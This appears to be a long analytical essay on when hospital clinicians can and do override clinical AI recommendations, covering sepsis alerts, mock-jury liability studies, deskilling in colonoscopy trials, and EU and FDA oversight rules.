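*Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarizes a story that Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the Wall Street Journal. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was sure it was wrong and thought the algorithm hadn't accounted for his leukemia. By her account, hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert. She needed a doctor's approval to depart from it, and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

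UC Davis described the rules differently, telling the Journal that it recommends such protocols but doesn't require them, and that nurses don't face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care." It said a nurse who feels strongly that a protocol doesn't suit her patient should use her judgment and contact the physician.

Both accounts may be sincere, since a protocol can be "recommended" in the written policy while the people running a shift treat it as an order. A nurse follows the rule she thinks applies, so an assessor who reads only the policy will miss the problem. It is also unclear from the hospital's reply whether the nurse can hold off on the blood draw until the physician calls back. If she ignores an alert for a patient who does have sepsis, her decision may look blatantly wrong afterward even if it was reasonable at the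 time.

Drawing blood may have been the right decision even though the result was negative. Leukemia weakens the immune system, so a missed infection could have killed the patient, and a blood test is a fairly easy way to settle a disagreement.

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, describes a more dangerous order in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. An ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol called for. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys couldn't cope with the fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician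 who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

A hospital spokesperson would not comment on the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its care teams. Hart's account doesn't establish whether the woman had sepsis or how the fluid would have affected her. If the account is accurate, though, the order changed because a doctor happened to be within earshot. Hart could refuse to give the fluid himself, but he couldn't prescribe something else, and the charge nurse could have asked another nurse to give it.

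#### When an approval rule helps

Requiring nurses to get a doctor's approval before dismissing an alert can be reasonable, because it gives the patient a second opinion, but nurses may stop asking. Suppose the nurses on a ward think 40 alerts a month are wrong, and they are right about 30 of them. Without the rule, they dismiss all 40. With it, they have to wait a long time for a call back after each request, so they ask about only 20. The doctor approves all 15 of the justified requests and one of the five mistaken ones.

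| | Justified overrides | Mistaken overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses decide alone | 30 | 10 |
| Nurses need approval | 15 | 1 |

The rule prevents nine mistaken overrides, but it also prevents 15 justified ones. This may be worthwhile if the protocol calls for a blood test, since nine dismissed cases of sepsis are much worse than 15 needless blood draws. The rule looks much worse if the protocol calls for rapid fluids and some of the patients are on dialysis. A hospital could keep most of the benefit by letting the nurse pause the fluids while she waits for a doctor, and by setting a deadline for the doctor to answer.

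#### How common the problem is

National Nurses United, an American nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 24% (about 250 nurses) said that AI had prompted them to make choices about patient care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. So about 16% of all the nurses surveyed said they had been prompted this way and could not override the algorithm on their own.

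The survey is weak evidence about nurses in general. Becker's Hospital Review doesn't explain how the union recruited respondents, and nurses who had clashed with a tool may have been more likely to answer. Nurses' unions have also campaigned against hospitals' use of untested AI, and Beebe represents one of them, the California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United. The survey doesn't show how often the nurses were right about the patient, or whether the 31% faced a written ban or only believed they did. Still, a hospital can ask its own staff the same questions in an afternoon and compare the answers with its policy.

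The assessment should also check what the software allows. An assessor can log in to a practice system with a nurse's account, open a sepsis alert for an invented patient, and try to decline it. If the only choices are "start protocol" and "remind me in 10 minutes," the nurse can't decline the alert, whatever the policy says. California has passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when using clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). This kind of test is one way to check whether a facility has done so.

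### Time and workload

A nurse allowed to decline an alert still needs time to examine the patient. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that its monitoring tools support clinicians, that care teams still make the decisions, and that it tests and monitors the systems.

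An assessor can work out whether a policy of checking every alert is realistic. If a nurse gets 20 alerts in a 12-hour shift and a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all takes three hours and 20 minutes. A nurse with an hour to spare will either skip most of the checks or do them badly.

#### Relying on the tool more

Time pressure may make people rely more on a tool. In the experiment with 28 pathology experts described earlier, Rosbach and colleagues gave participants a ten-second countdown for half of the tissue images. The countdown didn't make experts abandon correct judgments for the AI's wrong ones more often. When they did abandon one, their estimates of the share of tumor cells were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but each condition had only 19 such cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

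There is firmer evidence that the countdown increased the AI's influence. On a 0-to-1 influence score like the one described earlier, the experts averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

The experts may have been right to move their estimates closer to the AI's. When they worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With the AI, the error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. A hurried expert's estimate is less accurate, so the AI's deserves more weight. The danger is that the experts moved toward the AI's estimates even when these were poor. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists usually feel rushed because they have too many cases, and a countdown on one image may not affect them as a long day does.

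#### Using the tool less

Doctors in an emergency department did the opposite during long shifts. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in August, describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a tool built on several LLMs. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that the trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the tool and one without. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no harm to patients. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

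Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% of opportunities over the four weeks. Each extra hour on shift also lowered the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor with a 70% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have a 39% chance after four hours and a 14% chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline during shifts to fatigue. That is plausible, but a doctor eight hours into a shift may also have more patients, or may already have made the decisions for which the tool was useful. Fatigue also doesn't easily explain why use fell from week to week. The doctors may have lost interest once the tool was no longer new, or learned which questions were worth asking. They were more likely to use SHAKED for radiology consultations, so they hadn't rejected it altogether.

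A doctor who doesn't open a tool isn't overriding it, because she never sees a recommendation. But if 99% of the tool's outputs are appropriate, she misses good advice much more often than she avoids bad advice.

The two studies involved different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. The pathologists had the AI's estimate in front of them, whereas the emergency doctors had to open SHAKED. A tired clinician may do whatever takes the least effort. If so, she will neglect a tool she has to open and accept an order set that is already filled in. A hospital should therefore find out what each tool does when a busy clinician does nothing.

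An assessor can use the log to sort recommendations by the hour of the shift and by how many patients the clinician had, then look at how long each one stayed on screen before the clinician accepted it. If that time drops from 40 seconds in the morning to three seconds at night, staff have probably stopped checking. To find out whether this harms patients, reviewers would need to compare the catch rate and the false override rate early and late in the shift.

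### The fear of a lawsuit

A doctor who wrongly overrides a recommendation leaves a record showing that she rejected the software's correct answer. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how jurors might react, in experiments published in *NEJM AI* and described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who was being sued after missing a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient, and the researchers counted those who said no as siding with the plaintiff.

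The scan and the radiologist's mistake stayed the same, but the researchers varied what participants learned about an AI system. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for each group:

| What participants learned | Sided with the plaintiff: brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
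| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, the share siding with the plaintiff was about 17 percentage points higher when the AI had flagged the bleed than when nobody mentioned AI. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, the radiologist fared about as well as when nobody mentioned AI.

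The table also shows that participants sided against the radiologist more often when she overrode correct AI advice than when she followed wrong advice. In the brain bleed case, 72.9% sided against her when she had rejected a correct flag, compared with 50% when she had agreed with a mistaken all-clear, although the patient suffered the same harm. For lung cancer, the gap was about 15 points.

If radiologists expect juries to think this way, they have a reason to act on flags they don't believe. Suppose a radiologist sees nothing wrong on 100 flagged scans and is right about 98. If she orders a follow-up test for every patient, 98 people have an unnecessary test, but she finds the two abnormalities she had missed. This could be good medicine if the test is quick and safe, but not if it is a lung biopsy. Baird, quoted in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical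 liability perception*, worries that the radiologist avoids the legal risk while patients bear the anxiety and discomfort, and everyone pays for the extra care.

Telling participants about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, especially in the brain bleed case. A hospital that has measured what share of its tool's flags are false could therefore give a clinician's lawyer useful evidence. But the researchers told participants that half of the flags were false. If a hospital had to report that only 5% were false, the figure might make rejecting a flag look reckless. The 1% error rate for all-clear results also seemed to excuse the radiologist who had agreed with the AI. As tools become more accurate, publishing their error rates may give clinicians a stronger legal incentive to comply rather than override.

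These results come from people who read a short case. They didn't hear from lawyers or expert witnesses, or deliberate with other jurors. The researchers also tested only cases in which a doctor missed a finding. They didn't ask how jurors would judge the night doctor if she gave two liters of fluid because of a false sepsis alert and the man's lungs filled. So the experiments don't show that following AI is always legally safer.

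#### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues later tested whether a radiologist could reduce the risk by working differently. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old emergency patient with a brain bleed. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make bleeding worse, and suffered permanent brain damage.

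When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff. When the radiologist had read it before seeing the flag and again afterward, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. It isn't clear whether the second reading mattered to participants or the fact that the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the flag. A group in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag would have helped separate the two.

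The second reading did not help this patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Double reading could give a hospital's radiologists some legal protection without catching any more errors. Answering first can also make clinicians stick to their own answers when the AI is right, and it takes time, which the nurses and emergency doctors above were already short of.

#### Who gets the blame

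Researchers at Johns Hopkins argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that clinicians may be blamed for errors they had little chance of preventing, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). People see the human operator as controlling the technology, so they assign that person too much responsibility. The researchers noted that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the companies that sell AI, the health systems that adopt it, or regulators.

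The argument is strongest where clinicians have control mostly in name. It seems fair to hold a radiologist responsible for a careless decision when she can inspect a flagged spot for as long as she likes, but much less fair to blame a doctor who had two minutes to act on a risk score and no way to check it.

Contracts can widen the gap between responsibility and control. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer wasn't held liable, because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A hospital could sign such an agreement and then order its staff to follow the tool's alerts, which would leave doctors formally responsible for decisions the hospital had already made.

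There are few precedents of this kind, so it is hard to predict how courts will treat a clinician who overrides AI or one who follows it. Penn State explains that most malpractice claims end in private settlements, and those that reach court can take years. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are coming to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems do. The Alabama result suggests the opposite, at least for tools with a carefully worded license.

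#### The proposed liability shield

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, wants legislation to settle the matter. In October 2026 it published a liability framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can leave the customer paying when a vendor's product causes harm. In a separate framework on AI that performs clinical functions, the AMA would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). By that standard, a hospital that requires staff to follow an alert would carry much of the responsibility for the result.

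On November 9, the AMA's policymaking body went further and called for a liability shield. It wants state and federal laws to protect physicians in several situations:

- An AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended.
- The physician chooses not to use an AI tool, or declines to follow its recommendation. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports this part of the policy.
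- A hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product and it causes a harmful error. The organization that required it would then be responsible.

The AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. It worries that a system could recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete test results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the physician might have no way to check the inputs.

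The AMA represents the physicians who would benefit from its policy, which has no legal force. Still, protecting physicians whether they follow or decline a recommendation would address the imbalance in the mock-jury results better than protecting only those who follow it. But such broad protection would also cover a doctor who accepted every recommendation without reading it, or one who rejected them all. A narrower law could protect either decision only if the physician had looked at the available evidence and recorded a reason. This would encourage checking but add paperwork.

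The policy as reported covers physicians, so it would do little for Beebe or Hart. Their immediate worries were a supervisor and a disciplinary process, and a hospital can change both without new legislation.

### Questions for staff and for hospital policy

An assessor should ask staff about real events, because a nurse who is asked whether she feels free to override will often repeat the policy. It helps to speak to staff without their managers present and to include night staff, juniors and temporary workers, who are likely to have the least power to object. The table pairs each question with something the assessor can check the answer against.

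| Ask staff | Check |
|---|---|
| When did you last think a recommendation was wrong, and what did you do? | The log and the patient's chart |
| Whose permission do you need to decline one, and how long does it take to get at night? | The written protocol, and a timed call on a night shift |
| What can you pause or stop while you wait? | The buttons that work from a nurse's account |
| What happened to the last colleague who declined a recommendation and was wrong? | Incident reports and disciplinary records |
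| What happened to the last colleague who followed a wrong one? | The same records |
| How many recommendations can you check properly on a busy shift? | The number each person receives, and how quickly they accept them |
| Have you ordered a test only because the software flagged something? | Follow-up tests after flags that the clinician thought were false |
| Who would defend you if a patient sued? | The vendor's contract and the hospital's insurance policy |

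Comparing the answers to the two questions about colleagues can help show whether staff feel free to override. If the hospital disciplined someone for a mistaken override but treated a wrong alert that someone followed as a software problem, staff will have learned that following a wrong alert is safer for them than overriding a correct one.

If staff describe a rule that differs from the written policy, the hospital should assume they are following the rule they described, and correct whatever gave them that impression. It shouldn't remove every obstacle to overriding, though. Before dropping an approval rule, it can review the last 50 override requests to see how many were justified, and ask staff about times they wanted to override but didn't request approval.

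## Keeping the skill that overriding depends on

A clinician who has the time and authority to override still has to recognize a wrong recommendation. Radiologists learn to spot nodules by looking at thousands of scans, and they keep the skill by continuing to look. If software does this for them, they get less of the practice they need to notice its mistakes. *Ontological deskilling* reports Heudel and colleagues' account of this loop, in which clinicians practice less, leave more of the thinking to the system, and shift from doing a task to monitoring it.

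If clinicians lose skill by relying on a tool, that loss could cancel much of the benefit of improving the tool. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and clinicians catch 60, so 40 reach patients. A new version makes only 50 errors, but after years of relying on it, clinicians catch just 15. That leaves 35 errors that reach patients, only five fewer than before.

### Losing a skill, never acquiring it, and not using it

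In *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, Berzin and Topol (2025) distinguish deskilling, the loss of a skill, from never-skilling, the failure to acquire it. They also describe mis-skilling, in which clinicians adopt the AI's errors or biases.

A clinician may also have a skill and not use it. A radiologist who can find nodules may stop searching carefully because the software is searching too. If she has to read scans without the software and knows that her reading matters, she should do as well as before almost immediately. A radiologist who has lost the skill will need practice, and a trainee who never had it will need teaching.

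An experiment outside medicine shows that performance can suffer quickly without any loss of skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, and some of these people had an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Those who had used AI did worse. They can hardly have forgotten fractions in that time, so they probably made less effort or had missed the practice that the others got.

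### Colonoscopies in Poland

*Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI software marks possible growths on the live video.

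Four Polish centers introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues looked back at colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out each center's first 100 colonoscopies after the software arrived, while staff were getting used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

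| Colonoscopies without AI | Before the software arrived | After it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of colonoscopies | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per 100 colonoscopies | 54 | 43 |
| Advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The other differences could be due to chance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that steady detection of advanced adenomas is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. But an endoscopist who looks less carefully would probably miss small growths first, so skill may still have declined.

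On days when the software was on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, about 3 percentage points more than on days when it was off. That rate was also 3 points lower than before the software was introduced, but this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials comparing AI with no AI may exaggerate its benefit if using AI has already made the doctors in the comparison group worse.

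#### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and age.

The suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, is harder to adjust for. It let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the records don't show. The researchers also had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were hurrying.

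Five endoscopists, all women, did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. Their detection rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. Detection also fell most at the centers where it had started highest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

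Even if the software did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI, which describes people who still have a skill but are not using it. That seems more likely than experts with 28 years' experience losing the skill within three months. In a later reply to critics, three of the researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

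### Later studies in Norway and Japan

In a Norwegian trial, endoscopists who had used AI for a period showed no lasting decline in how often their colonoscopies found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period.

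| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement with AI was statistically significant. This group also found polyps more often after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which endoscopist did each colonoscopy. This comparison gives no sign that the group lost skill or learned much from the AI, although it did not adjust for differences between patients.

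The trial is weaker evidence against the Polish result than it looks. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested endoscopists who no longer had the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so a temporary effect could have worn off. They also didn't count the smallest polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors became worse at finding. The experienced Norwegians got no benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The trial's confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

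*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tested endoscopists who were still using AI. The three-year study took place at one Japanese center where half of the endoscopy rooms had the software. Across 4,712 colonoscopies, detection in the rooms without it did not decline, and the endoscopists who had been best at finding adenomas kept improving.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that endoscopists found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without the software, and found the cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. It argues that the differences are too large to be chance, but they could still reflect differences between the patients, whom the researchers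 matched but did not randomize. If the letter is right, AI can make doctors miss things while it is running, even when they have lost no skill.

### From finding polyps to choosing treatments

The Polish study measured how well doctors search without help. That skill matters most for errors of omission, such as a polyp the software fails to mark. The study didn't test whether endoscopists reject a wrong mark, and it is even weaker evidence about whether a doctor would reject a wrong dose.

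The night doctor who doubts a sepsis alert uses different skills. She has to know that steroids raise the white cell count, and to weigh the danger of fluid against the danger of delay. Research on pilots gives some reason to worry about such skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. However, the Polish researchers cite another study in which automation reduced manual flying skill.

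A loss of skill in treatment decisions would also be harder to notice. An endoscopy unit can track how often each doctor finds adenomas, but a doctor who chooses a poor fluid dose rarely learns that another would have worked better. But a sepsis tool takes over only one of a doctor's decisions. She still examines patients and prescribes for other illnesses, so she keeps using much of the same knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct evidence of deskilling in treatment decisions, so it would be wrong to apply the 6-point fall to them.

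### Clinicians who train with AI

Never-skilling is hard to detect because a trainee has no earlier level of skill to compare against. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an editorial warning that trainees could come to rely on colonoscopy software, which would hide their weaknesses until they had to work without it.

Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainees in German general practice between March and June 2026. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, often to suggest possible diagnoses. Fourteen said the decision remained the physician's. Nine said they judged the AI's answers by their own medical knowledge, and one said that to notice a mistake, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge." The trainees with the most reason to ask the AI about a problem are therefore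 the least able to check its answer, because they know the least about it. Twelve also compared answers with guidelines or other standard sources, which helps if they have time.

Dreher and colleagues contacted 48 trainees, but only 17 took part in the interviews. Nine of the 17 used AI to confirm an opinion they had already formed. One said this was partly because there was no senior physician to call, as there would be in a hospital. Eleven worried about losing the ability to think critically, but the interviews can't show whether any of them had lost it.

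Controlled studies suggest that the effect on learners depends on how they use the AI. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial by Teng and colleagues in which 111 medical students answered 25 exam questions. Correct LLM explanations didn't improve accuracy, and plausible but misleading ones made students less accurate than those working alone. Students who saw the misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. The students were tested only once, so the trial shows how easily beginners can be misled but not what they learn over time.

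Hong, Huang and Gao (2026), in *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, randomly assigned 45 first-year residents in China to study with textbooks and websites, ChatGPT alone, or ChatGPT and a weekly session in which a teacher corrected its answers. Total study time was the same for all three groups. After three weeks, the groups' average exam scores were 111, 120 and 128 out of 150, respectively. Only the group with a teacher did significantly better than the others. The article gives two different p-values for its main result, which is a reason for caution, and the exam didn't test whether residents could spot bad advice about a patient.

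AI can also teach skills that last after the help stops. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees who practiced suturing while software showed them an expert's movements still did better than a control group in three sessions without the guidance. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students did worse in mathematics after practicing with unrestricted AI, but a tutor program designed to guide them largely avoided this harm. Tools that give trainees the diagnosis are closer to the unrestricted AI than to the tutor.

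### Whether some loss is acceptable

Many clinicians share the trainees' worry. In a 2026 survey reported in Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 74% of doctors and nurses named deskilling as one of the greatest risks of relying too heavily on AI, and 73% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an AI answer without consulting another source. Both figures are opinions, not measurements of skill. Healthcare Dive notes that the survey covered just over 350 health professionals and that Wolters Kluwer sells its own AI product for clinical decisions.

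Charlotte Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University, thinks some deskilling is inevitable and not necessarily bad. In comments to Medscape quoted by Pakenham-Walsh (2025), in *Dr Bot*, she argues that if AI becomes consistently better at a technical task, making doctors keep doing it just to preserve their expertise could harm patients. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, similarly describe doctors shifting their attention to other work, as people did with calculators and autopilot. They consider this shift unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

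Blease's argument is a good one for the task itself, but it weakens the case for letting clinicians override the result. In the earlier example, clinicians who caught 40% of a tool's errors and rejected 5% of its right recommendations helped on balance only if the tool was wrong more than 11% of the time. If loss of skill changes those rates to 20% and 8%, that threshold rises to 29%. Patients would then usually do better if clinicians didn't override the tool, even though they still could.

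Clinicians who have lost a skill could still catch errors that don't require it. A doctor who can no longer estimate a dose can see that the record lists the wrong weight, learn from a nurse that the patient missed a tablet, or tell the system's operators that it has stopped working. But she can't judge whether a plausible dose is wrong for a particular patient.

Fertility clinics use software to assess embryos. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* notes that embryologists who have lost the skill of assessing embryos themselves couldn't check the software for bias. They would also struggle if it failed or if they moved to a clinic without it. A hospital that lets most of its staff give up a skill therefore needs to keep some people who still have it.

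### Keeping the skill in practice

The most direct remedy is to work regularly without the system. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling this, either in routine care or in simulation. But the Polish endoscopists were already doing nearly half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI, and their detection fell anyway. If the AI caused that fall, working without it isn't enough by itself. Telling the doctors how many adenomas they found without AI might help if the problem was attention, though nobody tested this.

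Working without a good tool also makes care worse for patients. In the study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals that Calafiore describes, adenoma detection rose by about 4 percentage points where the software was available and fell slightly elsewhere. At that rate, switching it off for 100 colonoscopies would mean finding adenomas in about five fewer patients. Practicing on recorded cases avoids this harm. For tasks such as reading scans, clinicians can also avoid it by answering before they see the AI's output, since they get the practice and the patient still gets the AI's help.

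A hospital can also plant errors in recorded cases and tell clinicians immediately afterward what they missed. Six of the German trainees asked to see examples of AI mistakes, and the ultrasound residents did best when a teacher corrected the AI's answers. These findings are encouraging, but they don't show that planted errors preserve skill over years. The exercises should also include plenty of correct recommendations, or clinicians may learn to reject more recommendations, including correct ones.

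Periodic testing can show whether these measures are working. *AI as Teammate* (2026) calls deskilling the most visible kind of skill problem, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. But the decline is visible only if the hospital assessed them before introducing the tool. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, since good results with the tool can hide a decline in unaided performance.

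A single doctor's routine results are usually too few to show whether her skill has declined. Reliably detecting a fall from 28% to 22% in one endoscopist's adenoma detection rate would take about 800 colonoscopies before the tool is introduced and 800 after, and the Polish endoscopists averaged about 40 in each period. A test using recorded cases with known answers needs far fewer cases, because most of them can contain something to find. The hospital should test staff on comparable sets of cases before it switches the tool on and every year afterward. Some of the cases should show a wrong recommendation on screen. If a doctor's unaided score holds steady but she catches fewer of the wrong recommendations, she probably still has the skill and has stopped using it.

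## Deciding when human review counts as a safeguard

Rules on human oversight in Europe and the United States focus mostly on whether a clinician could reject a tool's output. A tool can pass that test even when no one knows how many of its wrong recommendations clinicians catch, although a hospital can measure this.

### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act has an article on human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

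- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

This article does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of August 2, 2028, for AI in products that have their own safety laws. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a law firm's summary, places medical devices in that group. A system on the market by then falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

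Suppose two hospitals buy the same dosing tool, and both give doctors an override button, a manual and an hour of training on automation bias. Doctors catch 70 of every 100 wrong doses at the first hospital and 10 at the second. A regulator could argue that doctors at the second hospital aren't overseeing the tool "effectively", but Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure the rate.

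The article sets a stricter rule for software that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The article does not require two people to confirm a recommended dose of chemotherapy.

### The American rule

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a tool as a medical device. A 2016 law exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria. The last requires that the software be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

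The FDA's January 2026 guidance recommends that developers meet this criterion by describing in plain language how the model works, which patients' data they used and how well the model performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected data for the patient being viewed. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways.

The FDA doesn't think clinicians can independently review urgent recommendations, because they are unlikely to have time and automation bias increases under pressure. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours therefore remains a regulated device, while software that estimates longer-term risk from weight, smoking and blood pressure may not be one. The night doctor's sepsis alert would presumably count as urgent. Other cases are less obvious, and Covington's *5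 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time critical."

But a reviewer needs more than time. One of the FDA's examples is software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant. The agency doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements for this software if the software meets the other criteria. A surgeon may have weeks to read about how the developers tested the model. But even after reviewing the basis for the estimate, she may be unable to check the estimate itself, as with the one-year death risk discussed earlier.

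Under the guidance, developers may need usability testing "in some cases," so a tool can qualify for the exemption even if nobody has measured how many of its errors clinicians catch.

State law can protect a clinician's authority more directly. California's law on clinicians' independent judgment should help a nurse who wants to decline a sepsis alert, but it won't help her recognize which alerts to decline.

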